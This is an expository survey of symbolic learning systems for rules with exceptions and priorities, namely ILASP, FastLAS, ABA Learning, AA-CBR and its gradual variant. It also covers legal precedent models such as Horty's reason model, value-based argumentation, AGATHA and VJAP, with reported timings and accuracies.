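With n permitted rules there are 2ⁿ possible theories, and even deciding whether any of them fits the examples is presumably harder, in general, than the problems in NP. ILASP translates the search into an answer set program and passes it to an existing solver, Clingo, rather than testing the theories one at a time. Each new version of ILASP removed a bottleneck in the previous one.

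ILASP1, from 2014, handled negative examples inefficiently. For each theory length, it first found every theory that covered the positive examples but also a negative one, and then excluded these theories one by one. When it learned the rules of sudoku from 283 candidate rules, it had to exclude 332,437 theories, which took 486 seconds. ILASP2 instead extracts the reason a theory fails, such as an unwanted answer set, and excludes every theory that fails for that reason. On the same task, it needed nine reasons and took 0.69 seconds.

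Both versions encoded all the examples at once, so they were slow when there were many. ILASP2i, from 2016, starts with an empty theory and an empty list of relevant examples. It looks for an example that the current theory gets wrong, adds it to the list, learns a new theory from the list, and repeats until it finds no more mistakes. It checks all the examples again in every round because a new rule can withdraw an earlier conclusion. For the same reason, it would not be safe to set an example aside once a rule covers it, as greedy learners do. For interviews over five days with 200 orderings, ILASP2i cut the time from 1,142 to 124 seconds.

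Mislabeled examples caused a new difficulty for ILASP2i. It may ignore an example for a small penalty, so it has to collect many similar examples before covering them becomes worthwhile. ILASP3 translates each mistake into a coverage constraint, a condition on which rules the theory contains, such as "at least one of rules 1, 3 and 5". It then checks which other examples need the same condition, and a theory that violates it incurs the penalties for all of them at once.

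These constraints could become extremely long because ILASP3 made them exact. ILASP4 uses shorter ones. A theory must satisfy them to cover the example, but satisfying them may not be enough. ILASP4 may therefore have to return to the same example several times, but each round is usually much faster. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, proves that both versions return an optimal theory whenever a solution exists, given enough time and memory. He reports the following times in seconds, with a range for the two variants of ILASP4.

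| Task | Permitted rules | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview preferences, five days | 180 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 6.6–6.8 |
| Journey preferences | 117 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Legal moves in a grid, with an invented predicate | 146 | 2.6 | 1,092 | 12–15 |
| Graphs with a round trip through every node, 5% of labels wrong | 104 | over 1,800 | 63 | 44–47 |

On small tasks with correct labels, the simpler ILASP2i is often faster than the newest version. The grid task shows that ILASP can invent predicates, contrary to Shakerin and Gupta's description of it, although doing so made ILASP3 very slow.

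All these versions are still limited by having to list every permitted rule before they start. FastLAS, a separate system from 2020, uses the examples to build a much smaller set of rules that is certain to contain an optimal theory. At first it could learn only predicates that appear directly in the examples, and *NeuralFastLAS* (2023) describes it as a system for this kind of task. An extension in 2021 relaxed this restriction. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) covers two algorithms in version 2.2.0, `--opl` and `--nopl`, which behave differently.

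FastLAS gained this speed by supporting only part of ILASP's language. According to Law, even the extended version could not learn recursive definitions, invent predicates or learn weak constraints. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FastLAS still cannot learn weak constraints from ordering examples. Learning a ranking of outcomes therefore still requires ILASP.

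### Penalties for examples that may be wrong

If some labels are wrong, a theory that covers every example may be impossible or undesirable. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, give each example a penalty and minimize

    score = number of literals in the theory + penalties of the examples it does not cover

The theory must cover any example with an infinite penalty. The four promise cases show how much the size of the penalty matters.

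| Theory | Literals | Cases wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| `keep :- promise.` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| `keep :- promise, not emergency.` | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At a penalty of 1, four cases do not justify any rule, so ILASP would treat both "keep" verdicts as errors. At a penalty of 2, it would learn the promise rule and its exception.

Law and colleagues faced the same issue in a dataset of video annotations that record when two people are meeting. Of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, only 22 showed a change in who was meeting. They gave these pairs a penalty of 100, because with a penalty of 1, ILASP3 would probably have treated them as noise and learned nothing. FOLD-SE's threshold can similarly delete a rare exception, but penalties let the user protect particular cases. Unlike some other systems, ILASP3 does not require an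 estimate of how many labels are wrong, but someone still has to decide how much an uncovered case matters compared with a longer theory.

### Learning journey preferences

Journey planning is ILASP's best-studied preference task. A journey consists of legs, each with a mode of transport, a distance and a crime rating for the area. Law and colleagues give an example of a learned theory:

    :~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3. [1@3, L, C]
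    :~ leg_mode(L, bus). [1@2, L]
    :~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D). [D@1, L, D]

This traveler cares most about not walking through dangerous areas, then about taking few buses, and finally about walking a short distance. The theory assigns these costs to three possible journeys:

| Journey | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 500 m in a safe area, then take a bus | 0 | 1 | 500 |
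| Take a bus, then walk 1,000 m in a dangerous area | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Take two buses | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first journey beats the second at level 3 and the third at level 2. But a single choice is weak evidence for these reasons. In the original example, the first journey is 3,500 meters long in total and the second is 5,000, so a one-condition preference for shorter journeys would explain the choice between them just as well. ILASP looks for the shortest theory that fits the examples, so it would learn the longer one only from further choices, such as a long safe walk over a short dangerous one.

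For their 2016 experiment, Law and colleagues generated journeys with a city traffic simulator and added random crime ratings. They drew 100 sets of one to three weak constraints to represent the preferences of imaginary travelers. Each ordering example paired one of a traveler's best journeys with a worse alternative. ILASP2i often failed to predict that two journeys were equally good because its examples included no such pairs, so they ran the experiment again with ties as half of the examples. In 2018 they repeated the task with ILASP3 and deliberately mislabeled some of the orderings.

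| Ordering examples | Wrong labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| about 20, no ties | none | about 85% |
| 40, half of them ties | none | about 93% |
| up to 200, half of them ties | 20% | over 90% |
| up to 100 | 40% | just under 80% |

ILASP2 ran out of memory when given more than 200 orderings. With 200, ILASP2i was already more than a hundred times faster than ILASP2. ILASP3 took just over a minute on average with 200 orderings, a fifth of them labeled incorrectly. In Law's later benchmark, which had correct labels, every ILASP version he tested took less than three seconds on 200 orderings. That benchmark allows 117 weak constraints, which gives about 267,000 possible theories of up to three constraints each.

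These accuracies are probably higher than they would be for real travelers. The experimenters drew the imaginary travelers' preferences from the same set of weak constraints that ILASP searched, so the search space always contained a correct theory. Real people may care about something that the language bias leaves out, or may have inconsistent preferences.

Law and colleagues also tested ILASP3 on two surveys of real people. In one, 60 people compared ten cars in pairs, and some of their answers were inconsistent, so no theory could cover them all. ILASP3 correctly predicted 88 percent of the held-out comparisons. Earlier researchers had reported 83 percent for a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, and 73 percent for ALEPH, which cannot learn weak constraints. This test was fairly easy, because a missing comparison can often be inferred from the others. When Law and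 colleagues held out every comparison involving one car, ILASP3 still scored 86 percent. In the other survey, about sushi, it scored 84 percent, compared with 81 percent for the best alternative, a decision tree.

One of the theories ILASP learned for the first car buyer has four preferences in strict order of priority: hybrids over other cars, then automatic sedans, then small engines, and finally sedans over SUVs. ILASP learned this order from pairwise choices alone.

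### Who writes the language bias

ILASP's guarantee covers only the theories allowed by a person's choice of predicates, number of conditions per rule, possible weights and number of priority levels. If `emergency` is not among the predicates, ILASP cannot learn an exception for emergencies, however much data it has. If there is only one level and every weight is 1 or −1, it cannot learn that rescuing someone takes priority over keeping promises, no matter how many promises must be broken.

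A generous language bias takes more computation to search, since each additional rule it allows doubles the number of possible theories. For the video data, Law and colleagues used common sense to narrow the search, for example by forbidding rules that require two people to be both close together and far apart. This still left 3,370 rules. ILASP3 took 576 seconds, while OLED, a system that revises its theory as it reads the examples, took 107 seconds.

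Fossemò and colleagues encountered the same problem when they used ILASP to explain neural networks trained on people's food preferences. Their recipes contained 277 ingredients, which they sorted into 36 classes and then into 12 broader groups. They gave ILASP only the 12 groups to keep the running time manageable. A theory based on these groups can refer to meat or vegetables in general, but not to a particular ingredient that someone dislikes.

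Law and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the rule space is the main remaining bottleneck, and Law plans to combine ILASP with FastLAS's method of avoiding a full list of possible rules. They defend exact search on the grounds that the extra time often produces a more accurate theory. On the video data, ILASP3 had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for OLED, on a measure that combines missed and false detections. ILASP3 also scored higher than Inspire, an approximate system, on all ten versions of a task that involves dividing sentences into phrases, with average running times of up to 27 minutes. They concede that the optimal theory may not do best on new cases. They also consider the language bias an advantage, because people can use it to steer the search toward the kinds of theory they want.

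This defense is fairly convincing for small collections of moral or legal judgments. The choice of predicates is harder to defend, because whoever chooses them decides in advance which considerations can count. At least the declaration is short, and others can read and dispute it before learning begins.

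## Learning arguments and the attacks on them

FOLD and ILASP return sets of rules. Maurizio Proietti, Emanuele De Angelis and Francesca Toni think a learner should return arguments and the attacks on them. In their approach, ABA Learning, a default rule rests on an assumption, and an exception is an argument against that assumption. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) also describes the learning process as a debate, in which the program proposes a general rule and then looks for objections to it.

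### Assumptions, contraries and attacks

ABA stands for assumption-based argumentation, a formalism from the 1990s. A framework of this kind has four parts:

- a language, which contains every sentence that can occur
- a set of rules
- a set of assumptions, which are sentences a reasoner may take for granted
- a contrary for each assumption, which is the claim that defeats it

The promise theory from the first section becomes

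    keep(X)     ← promise(X), normal(X)
    abnormal(X) ← emergency(X)

The arrow means "if", `normal(X)` is an assumption, and `abnormal(X)` is its contrary.

An argument is a derivation of a claim from rules and assumptions. It attacks another argument if its claim is the contrary of an assumption the other uses. In case c3, which has a promise, rain and an emergency, one argument assumes `normal(c3)` and concludes `keep(c3)`. A second argument derives `abnormal(c3)` from the emergency without assuming anything, and it attacks the first.

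A semantics determines which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept. Each such set is called an extension and must be conflict-free, meaning that no argument in the set attacks itself or another argument in the set.

- To build the grounded extension, start with the arguments that nothing attacks. Add every argument that this set defends by attacking all its attackers, and repeat until nothing changes. There is always exactly one grounded extension.
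- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. There may be one, several or none.

In c3, the grounded and stable extensions both contain the argument for `abnormal(c3)` and exclude the one for `keep(c3)`. They differ when two arguments attack each other. If the promise and the emergency are rival defaults and neither has priority, the grounded extension contains neither verdict, but each verdict has its own stable extension. Stable extensions correspond to answer sets, and `normal(X)` corresponds to `not ab(X)`, so a program can translate the framework into an answer set program and pass it to an existing solver.

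### Deriving the emergency exception

ABA Learning uses four transformation rules: rote learning, folding, assumption introduction and fact deletion. On the four promise cases, they work as follows.

1. Rote learning adds the positive examples as facts, `keep(X) ← X = c1` and `keep(X) ← X = c2`. These fit all four verdicts but decide nothing about new cases.
2. Folding replaces the name of a case with one of its properties. Since c1 has a promise, the first fact becomes `keep(X) ← promise(X)`. This rule is wrong about c3.
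3. Assumption introduction makes the rule open to challenge by turning it into `keep(X) ← promise(X), α(X)`, where α is a new assumption with the contrary `c_α`. Rote learning then records the exception, `c_α(X) ← X = c3`.
4. Fact deletion removes `keep(X) ← X = c2`, because the general rule now covers c2.
5. Folding turns the recorded exception into `c_α(X) ← emergency(X)`.

The first few steps resemble Bain and Muggleton's repair from the early 1990s. But the learner can treat an exception in the same way as the original rule, so exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Suppose we add c5, the emergency in which others are already helping and the verdict is to keep the appointment. The emergency exception is now wrong about c5, so it receives an assumption β, and folding the new exception with `help` gives

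    keep(X) ← promise(X), α(X)
    c_α(X)  ← emergency(X), β(X)
    c_β(X)  ← help(X)

This is the nested theory that both FOLD and ILASP missed on the same five cases.

However, the derivation depended on folding with the right property at each step. At step 5, the learner could also have chosen the promise or the rain, since c3 has both. Choosing the promise gives `c_α(X) ← promise(X), α(X)`, an exception that attacks its own assumption. No stable extension then exists, so the learner has to backtrack. Whether the learner would also reject the rain depends on the semantics.

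### Cautious and brave learning

Proietti and Toni's first formulation used the grounded extension and left the order of the transformations largely open. *ABA Learning via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2023) switched to stable extensions and used an answer set solver to find the facts that rote learning should add. This version was cautious, meaning that a positive example had to hold in every stable extension. In one of the paper's examples, witnesses have testified against Mary, David and John, but only Mary is innocent, and the witness against her is a liar. The learned theory includes a rule that defendants are guilty if there is a witness against them, unless the witness is a liar.

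The 2024 version is brave, meaning that it needs only one stable extension that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It can therefore learn theories that leave some conflicts open. But brave learning can also accept poor explanations. If the learner folds the exception for c3 with `rain`, it can end up with

    keep(X) ← promise(X), α(X)
    c_α(X)  ← rain(X), β(X)
    c_β(X)  ← promise(X), α(X)

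Here α and β attack each other whenever there is both a promise and rain. One stable extension supports keeping the appointment in c2 but not in c3, so this theory counts as a solution. Other stable extensions reverse both conclusions, and the emergency has no effect on any of the extensions. A cautious learner would reject the theory, and so would a learner that uses the grounded extension.

De Angelis and colleagues prove that brave learning always terminates and that any theory it returns is correct in this sense. Brave learning can miss a solution that exists, because it reuses old assumptions so that it doesn't keep inventing new ones forever. A variant always finds a solution if there is one, but some of the rules it learns may name individual cases.

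They also compared their system with ILASP. Their system took at most 0.02 seconds on each of seven textbook problems, and 16 and 23 seconds on two medical datasets with about 700 cases each. ILASP solved five of the textbook problems in under two seconds each but exceeded the 15-minute limit on both medical datasets. On three other tasks, ILASP found no solution because the predicates it had could not express one. When the researchers added suitable predicates by hand for one of these tasks, ILASP solved it in about 37 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for their system.

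The results show the advantage of inventing assumptions automatically, but they are weaker evidence about speed. The experiments used ILASP's version 2 option, which is slow with many examples. ILASP also searches for the shortest theory, while brave ABA Learning stops at the first one that works.

### Taking the semantics as a parameter

By 2026, ABA learners existed for different semantics, each with its own algorithm. *X-ABALearn* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, July 2026) replaced them with one algorithm that takes the semantics as an input. Folding and assumption introduction work the same way under any semantics. Only rote learning and fact deletion change, because they have to check which examples the theory accepts. The system supports five semantics, including grounded, stable and the weaker admissible semantics. An admissible extension is a conflict-free set that counterattacks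 all its attackers, but it may leave out arguments that nothing attacks.

Three small tasks show how much the choice can matter. The first comes from Dimopoulos and Kakas's work in 1995. There are two ordinary birds, two penguins and two superpenguins, and the background knowledge says that superpenguins are penguins and penguins are birds. The labels say that one ordinary bird and one superpenguin fly and that one penguin does not. Under the grounded semantics, X-ABALearn learns

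    flies(X) ← bird(X), α1(X)
    c_α1(X)  ← penguin(X), α2(X)
    c_α2(X)  ← superpenguin(X)

This gives the right answer for all six animals. Under the admissible semantics, the learner stops after the first rule and finds no exceptions, because an admissible extension can omit the argument that the labeled penguin flies. The resulting theory predicts that the other penguin flies.

The second task is a version of the "Nixon diamond", a standard puzzle about conflicting defaults. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In X-ABALearn's version, two people are both Quakers and Republicans, and only the first is a pacifist. No general rule can tell them apart, so the learner fails under the grounded semantics. Under the other four, it returns a theory in which "normal Quaker" and "normal Republican" defeat each other:

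    pacifist(X)            ← quaker(X), normal_quaker(X)
    abnormal_quaker(X)     ← republican(X), normal_republican(X)
    abnormal_republican(X) ← quaker(X), normal_quaker(X)

One stable extension matches both labels, but the theory doesn't explain why the two people differ. The system predicts a claim if some extension contains it and fits all the training examples, so it predicts that every new Republican Quaker is a pacifist, even though the training examples were evenly split. Failure under the grounded semantics seems more informative here, because it shows that the case descriptions are missing something.

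One remedy is to look up a further fact. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, in *Agentified Argumentative Learning*, suggest that a learner could check Nixon's voting record. If the background knowledge includes the rules that pacifists vote against war and militarists vote for it, a vote for war leaves only the extension in which he is a militarist. They propose this for future systems and have not yet worked out the full algorithm.

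The third task concerns criminal convictions. The background knowledge includes a rule that a defendant is convicted if there is a reliable witness against them, but it doesn't define which witnesses are reliable. Bob was caught in the act. Carol testified against David and John, and Alex testified against Mary. Both witnesses are trustworthy, but the police obtained Alex's testimony unlawfully. In the labels, Bob, David and John are convicted and Mary is not.

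Under the grounded semantics, X-ABALearn learns that people caught in the act are convicted and that trustworthy witnesses are reliable unless their testimony is inadmissible. Under the other four semantics, it learns only the rule about people caught in the act. The existing rules already allow an extension in which Carol is reliable and Alex is not, so X-ABALearn does not learn what distinguishes them. It would therefore predict a conviction for a new defendant in exactly Mary's position.

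The grounded semantics does best on both the penguins and the convictions, but it is the slowest. The table gives learning times in seconds, with a limit of 900 seconds per run.

| Dataset (examples) | Share used | 2024 system, stable | X-ABALearn, stable | X-ABALearn, grounded | X-ABALearn, admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute (120) | all | 0.17 | 0.32 | 122 | 0.06 |
| Breast cancer (699) | 15% | 0.70 | 5.1 | 706 | 0.09 |
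| Breast cancer (699) | all | 18 | over 900 | over 900 | 1.8 |
| Autism (704) | 15% | 0.86 | 7.3 | over 900 | 0.09 |
| Autism (704) | all | 60 | over 900 | over 900 | 1.9 |

The admissible semantics is fast because it requires little. On the acute dataset, its theories were only 49 percent accurate, while those from the other four semantics were all 100 percent accurate. The grounded semantics therefore took longer than the stable one on this dataset without being more accurate.

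Most of the running time comes from how X-ABALearn represents the semantics. The 2024 system translates a theory directly into an answer set program, while X-ABALearn passes a description of the theory to a general-purpose interpreter. In one run of 544 seconds, preparing the program took 535 seconds and solving it took less than two. De Angelis and colleagues expect optimizing the program to help, but for now the flexible version is practical only for small problems.

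### Treating each case as an argument

An older method avoids searching for rules altogether. Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), which Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Toni introduced in 2016, treats every case in a casebase as an argument for its own verdict. There is also a default argument, which has no features and supports a default verdict. One case attacks another if

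- their verdicts differ,
- the attacking case has all the features of the other case and at least one more, and
- no case with the attacker's verdict lies between them in specificity.

To decide a new case, the method discards every past case with a feature that the new one lacks. It returns the default verdict if the default argument is in the grounded extension of the remaining cases.

In the promise cases, suppose the default is not to keep the appointment, which is also the verdict in c4. Case c1, which has only a promise, attacks the default. Case c3, which has a promise, rain and an emergency, attacks both c1 and c2. If a new case has only a promise, nothing attacks c1, so the verdict is to keep the appointment. If the new case also has rain and an emergency, c3 defeats c1 and c2, which restores the default.

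Now suppose there is an emergency on a dry day. Case c3 involved rain, so the method discards it, and the verdict is to keep the appointment. The rain was incidental, but AA-CBR treats every feature of an exceptional case as part of the exception until another case shows otherwise. Adding one dry emergency with the verdict "do not keep" would correct this.

De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025), in *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning*, show that this method is a special case of ABA Learning. Their greedy variant removes the choice of how to fold by using all the features of a case at once. It then deletes any rule that a more general one makes redundant, and only afterwards introduces assumptions. For the four promise cases, it gives

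    skip(X) ← α1(X)
    c_α1(X) ← promise(X), α2(X)
    c_α2(X) ← promise(X), rain(X), emergency(X)

These rules correspond to the default argument, c1 and c3. The greedy learner always terminates on a coherent casebase, which is one where cases with identical features have identical verdicts. The researchers prove that its rules then match the AA-CBR arguments one for one, apart from names. Incoherent casebases need the brave version.

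The proof gives AA-CBR a readable set of rules and gives ABA Learning a version with no search. But the rules keep AA-CBR's narrow exceptions. The 2025 paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these exceptions cause mistakes on real data.

Another practical limit of AA-CBR is that it originally required people to describe cases with yes-or-no features, so ages and incomes had to be converted by hand. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, instead train a decision tree and use its tests, such as "at most three prior offenses", as features. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 American defendants, to test how well the method predicts who will reoffend within two years. Accuracy was at most 68 percent, and they describe the method as competitive with decision trees while using fewer nodes.

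### Arguments with learned strengths

In AA-CBR, every attack by an accepted argument succeeds completely. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, let attacks vary in strength. In their model, Gradual AA-CBR, each case has a base score between 0 and 1. Cases with different verdicts attack each other with negative weights, and cases with the same verdict support each other with positive ones. The program repeatedly updates the strength of each argument a according to

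    strength(a) = max(0, base(a) + sum of weight(b, a) × strength(b))

where the sum covers every argument b that attacks or supports a. If an argument for keeping a promise has a base score of 0.5, and an emergency case with a strength of 0.8 attacks it with a weight of −0.5, its strength falls to 0.1. The model has one target argument for each possible verdict and predicts the verdict whose target ends up strongest. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can learn the scores and weights from the data, as it does in a neural network.

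| Dataset | AA-CBR | Neural network | Gradual AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Glioma (brain tumors) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | – | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Iris (three kinds of flower) | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These accuracies are a large improvement on AA-CBR, which could not handle the last two datasets. The comparison with neural networks is less impressive, because the network was about as simple as possible, with no hidden layers. The figures are also the best Gould and Toni observed. Training often got stuck predicting the same verdict for every case. It succeeded from 79 percent of the starting weights they tried on the iris data, but from only 16 percent on breast cancer and 11 percent on glioma.

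Gradual AA-CBR is also harder to interpret than AA-CBR. In AA-CBR, an exceptional case has all the features of the case it attacks and some more, so a reader can see what makes it exceptional. In these experiments, Gradual AA-CBR adds up each case's weighted features and treats the case with the higher total as more exceptional, even if the two have little in common. A user who inspects every weight may still not learn why one case is an exception to the other.

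### Recovering priorities from accepted conclusions

ABA Learning expresses priorities through attacks and does not return a separate ranking. ABA+ extends the formalism with explicit preferences between assumptions. If an attack relies on an assumption that is strictly less preferred than its target, the attack's direction reverses.

Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation*, infer the preferences people might hold from the conclusions they accept. The algorithm takes a framework and a conflict-free set of accepted assumptions, and lists the sets of preferences that would lead to those assumptions being accepted. For example, if Alice could travel by train or by plane and chooses the train, it infers that she prefers trains. Every listed set of preferences provably reproduces the accepted assumptions.

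The algorithm distinguishes three situations:

- Something attacks an accepted assumption, and no other accepted assumption defends it. The accepted assumption must then be strictly preferred to at least one of those behind the attack, and none of them may be preferred to it.
- An accepted assumption attacks a rejected one that does not attack back. The accepted one may be preferred, or the two may be equal.
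- Something attacks an accepted assumption, but another accepted assumption that nothing attacks defends it. Any preference between the attacker and its target is then possible.

The promise cases show why several rankings usually fit. In c3, the reason to help and the reason to keep the appointment attack each other, and people accept the reason to help. Nothing else defends it, so it must be the stronger of the two.

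In c5, the fact that others are already helping attacks the emergency, which attacks the promise. People accept the promise and reject the emergency. The promise may be stronger than the emergency, weaker or equally strong, because the help already defeats the emergency. The help may be stronger than the emergency or equal to it, so this single verdict is consistent with six sets of preferences.

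The number of sets of preferences that fit increases when an argument rests on more than one assumption. Suppose the case for keeping the appointment assumes both that the promise is still binding and that the friend is relying on it, and suppose people accept the opposing reason. If nothing else defends that reason, three sets of preferences fit, since either assumption or both may be weaker than it. If something else defends it, seven sets fit.

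*An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2024) studies the same problem for whole arguments. Many different preference rankings can produce the same pattern of successful attacks, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify which ranking a person holds. Listing all the possible rankings takes time that grows exponentially with the number of arguments, so the paper also presents an approximate algorithm.

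ILASP would return one of the shortest rankings that fit, without showing how many others fit equally well. A full list shows the uncertainty and can help people choose which cases to judge next. For example, an emergency with nobody else to help would show whether emergencies outweigh promises, but another emergency with help at hand would not, however many people judged it.

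## Reading priorities off decided legal cases

In many areas of law, people agree about which facts matter but not about which matter more. In a trade secret dispute, for example, the defendant may have bribed an employee to get the secret, which favors the plaintiff, but the plaintiff may have told outsiders about it, which favors the defendant. The judge has to decide which fact outweighs the other, and in a common law system later judges must respect that decision. Some researchers in AI and law therefore start with a list of reasons written by people and learn only their ranking, one decision at a time. The best-known account of this kind is the reason model of precedent, by John Horty, who also wrote *Reasons as Defaults*.

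### Factors

A factor is a fact pattern that favors one side. The idea grew out of HYPO, a 1980s program that generated arguments about American trade secret cases. HYPO described cases along dimensions. One was the number of outsiders who had learned the secret, with a higher number favoring the defendant. CATO, a 1997 program for teaching law students to argue with cases, replaced the dimensions with 26 factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists 13 for each side. Security measures and the bribery of an employee favor the plaintiff, while disclosure to outsiders and being able to work out the secret by examining the product favor the defendant.

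The absence of a factor does not normally help the other side. A plaintiff who took a few weak precautions may have neither the factor "security measures" nor its opposite, "no security measures". Someone has to judge whether the precautions were adequate before any ranking begins. The list of factors also acts as a language bias.

HYPO and CATO construct arguments for both sides. One side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first replies. The user then decides which side has the better argument. Horty's models go further by defining when a precedent determines the outcome.

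### The result model and the reason model

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, describe a decided case by its factors, its winner and its reason. The reason is a set of the winner's factors that the court considered sufficient. In the reason model, the decision creates the following priority:

- Any set of the winner's factors that includes the reason outranks any set of the loser's factors present in the case.

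The result model uses the same definition but always treats all the winner's factors in the case as the reason. It needs only the facts and the verdict, while the reason model also needs the court's explanation.

A casebase is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other. A court respects precedent if its decision leaves a consistent casebase consistent. (Real casebases may already contain clashing precedents.)

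Case c3, with a promise, rain and an emergency, shows the difference between the models. The promise favors keeping the appointment and the emergency favors skipping it. Every factor needs a side, so let rain be a weak reason to skip. The verdict in c3 was not to keep the appointment. If the judges gave the emergency as their reason, the reason model derives

    {emergency} > {promise}

while the result model derives only

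    {rain, emergency} > {promise}

Suppose a later court faces a promise and an emergency on a dry day. A decision to keep the appointment would rank the promise above the emergency. In the reason model, this contradicts c3, so the court must decide to skip. In the result model, either decision is consistent, because c3 ranks only rain and an emergency together above the promise. AA-CBR, which treats past cases as arguments, also took the rain into account, but it returned "keep" rather than allowing either decision.

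A later court can distinguish c3 if the new case has a further factor for the other side. In c5, other people are already helping, which favors keeping the appointment. Case c3 does not rank the emergency above the promise and the help together, so the court is free to decide either way. If it decides to keep the appointment for both reasons, it adds

    {promise, help} > {emergency}

But the court cannot give the promise alone as its reason, because that would again rank the promise above the emergency. Precedent therefore limits a court's reasons as well as its verdicts. Together, the decisions now work like the nested theory that ABA Learning found for the same cases, and the courts never had to revise an earlier decision.

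Applying the reason model takes very little computing. A precedent forces a verdict if the new case contains the precedent's whole reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Liu and colleagues also connect the model to machine learning. They reduce each case to its reason and the loser's factors, and prove that a casebase is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all these reduced cases and keeps the same winner whenever that side gains factors or its opponent loses some.

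Identifying the reason for a decision can be harder than applying it. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, Mason, a restaurant owner, had told only his bartenders how to make his popular "Lynchburg Lemonade". He then revealed part of the recipe to a sales representative, and the distillery used the drink in a national campaign. Mason won, although experts testified that others could easily copy the drink. The factors in his favor included his security measures and the uniqueness of the product. The court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed how easy the drink was to copy, so Bench-Capon concludes that security measures alone outrank ease of copying. A more cautious reader could include uniqueness in the reason and derive only the weaker priority that the two factors together outrank ease of copying.

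### Explaining priorities by values

Neither model ranks factors that no court has compared. An older approach, presented in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (Bench-Capon and Sartor, 2003), is meant to fill such gaps. It links each factor to a social value that the law promotes by deciding for the side the factor favors. A decision reveals a preference between sets of factors, and a preference between the linked values explains it. The same ranking of values can then settle conflicts between other factors.

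Their example uses three old cases in which someone interrupted the plaintiff's hunting or fishing.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v Post* (a fox) | none | plaintiff had not caught the animal | defendant |
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* (ducks) | earning a living, on own land | plaintiff had not caught the animals | plaintiff |
| *Young v Hitchens* (fish) | earning a living | plaintiff had not caught the animals, defendant also earning a living | defendant |

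If people must catch an animal before they can claim it, the law is clear and there is less litigation. Protecting people's livelihoods promotes productivity, and protecting landowners promotes the enjoyment of property.

Suppose the court has not yet decided *Young*. The plaintiff can argue that *Keeble* shows productivity outranks less litigation, so he should win too. The defendant can answer that Keeble owned his pond, so the case shows only that productivity and property together outrank less litigation. He can add that he was also earning a living, so a verdict for him would promote productivity as well as reduce litigation. Each argument belongs to a theory that fits both precedents, but the theories give different outcomes in *Young*. Values help a theory cover new cases, but they also add a choice that the data may not be enough to determine.

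*Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002) applies the same idea to arguments in general. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's. For example, an argument for keeping an appointment might promote trust, and an argument for staying to help might promote safety. If the second attacks the first, the attack fails only for audiences that rank trust above safety.

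Some conclusions hold under every ranking of values. If other people are already helping, the argument that nobody needs you attacks the argument for staying. Both arguments concern safety, so the attack succeeds for every audience, and everyone can accept keeping the appointment. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable. He proves that they can exist even among three arguments that attack one another in a circle. If two of them promote the same value and the third promotes a different one, every audience must accept the third.

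*AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) automated the construction of theories that explain decided cases. The program plays both sides of a dispute, taking turns to cite precedents, distinguish them, answer them with counterexamples, or add arbitrary preferences, which no case supports. Each move changes the theory. A scoring program rates theories higher if they are simple, explain many cases and contain few arbitrary preferences. AGATHA built ten theories of the animal cases, including the four that Bench-Capon and Sartor had worked out by hand.

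On trade secret cases, a complete search produced 106 theories from four precedents and 2,855 from eight. With a heuristic search, AGATHA could use all the available cases, and its best theory explained 31 of 33. AGATHA built and chose its theories using these same cases, so the result does not measure how well it would predict new cases. The result also depended heavily on the starting case. When AGATHA began with a case that had factors only for the defendant, its best theory explained 11 cases, or 24 once it included all the remaining factors.

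### Learning weights and rules from legal data

Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, tested the predictions of his system, VJAP, on cases it had not learned from. VJAP uses CATO's factors and four values: the plaintiff's property, the plaintiff's confidentiality, fair competition and the public's use of available information. People specified which factors affect which values, and VJAP learned 55 weights for the strength of these effects. It starts with random weights, adjusts one at a time and keeps changes that do not reduce accuracy. It occasionally accepts a less accurate set to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

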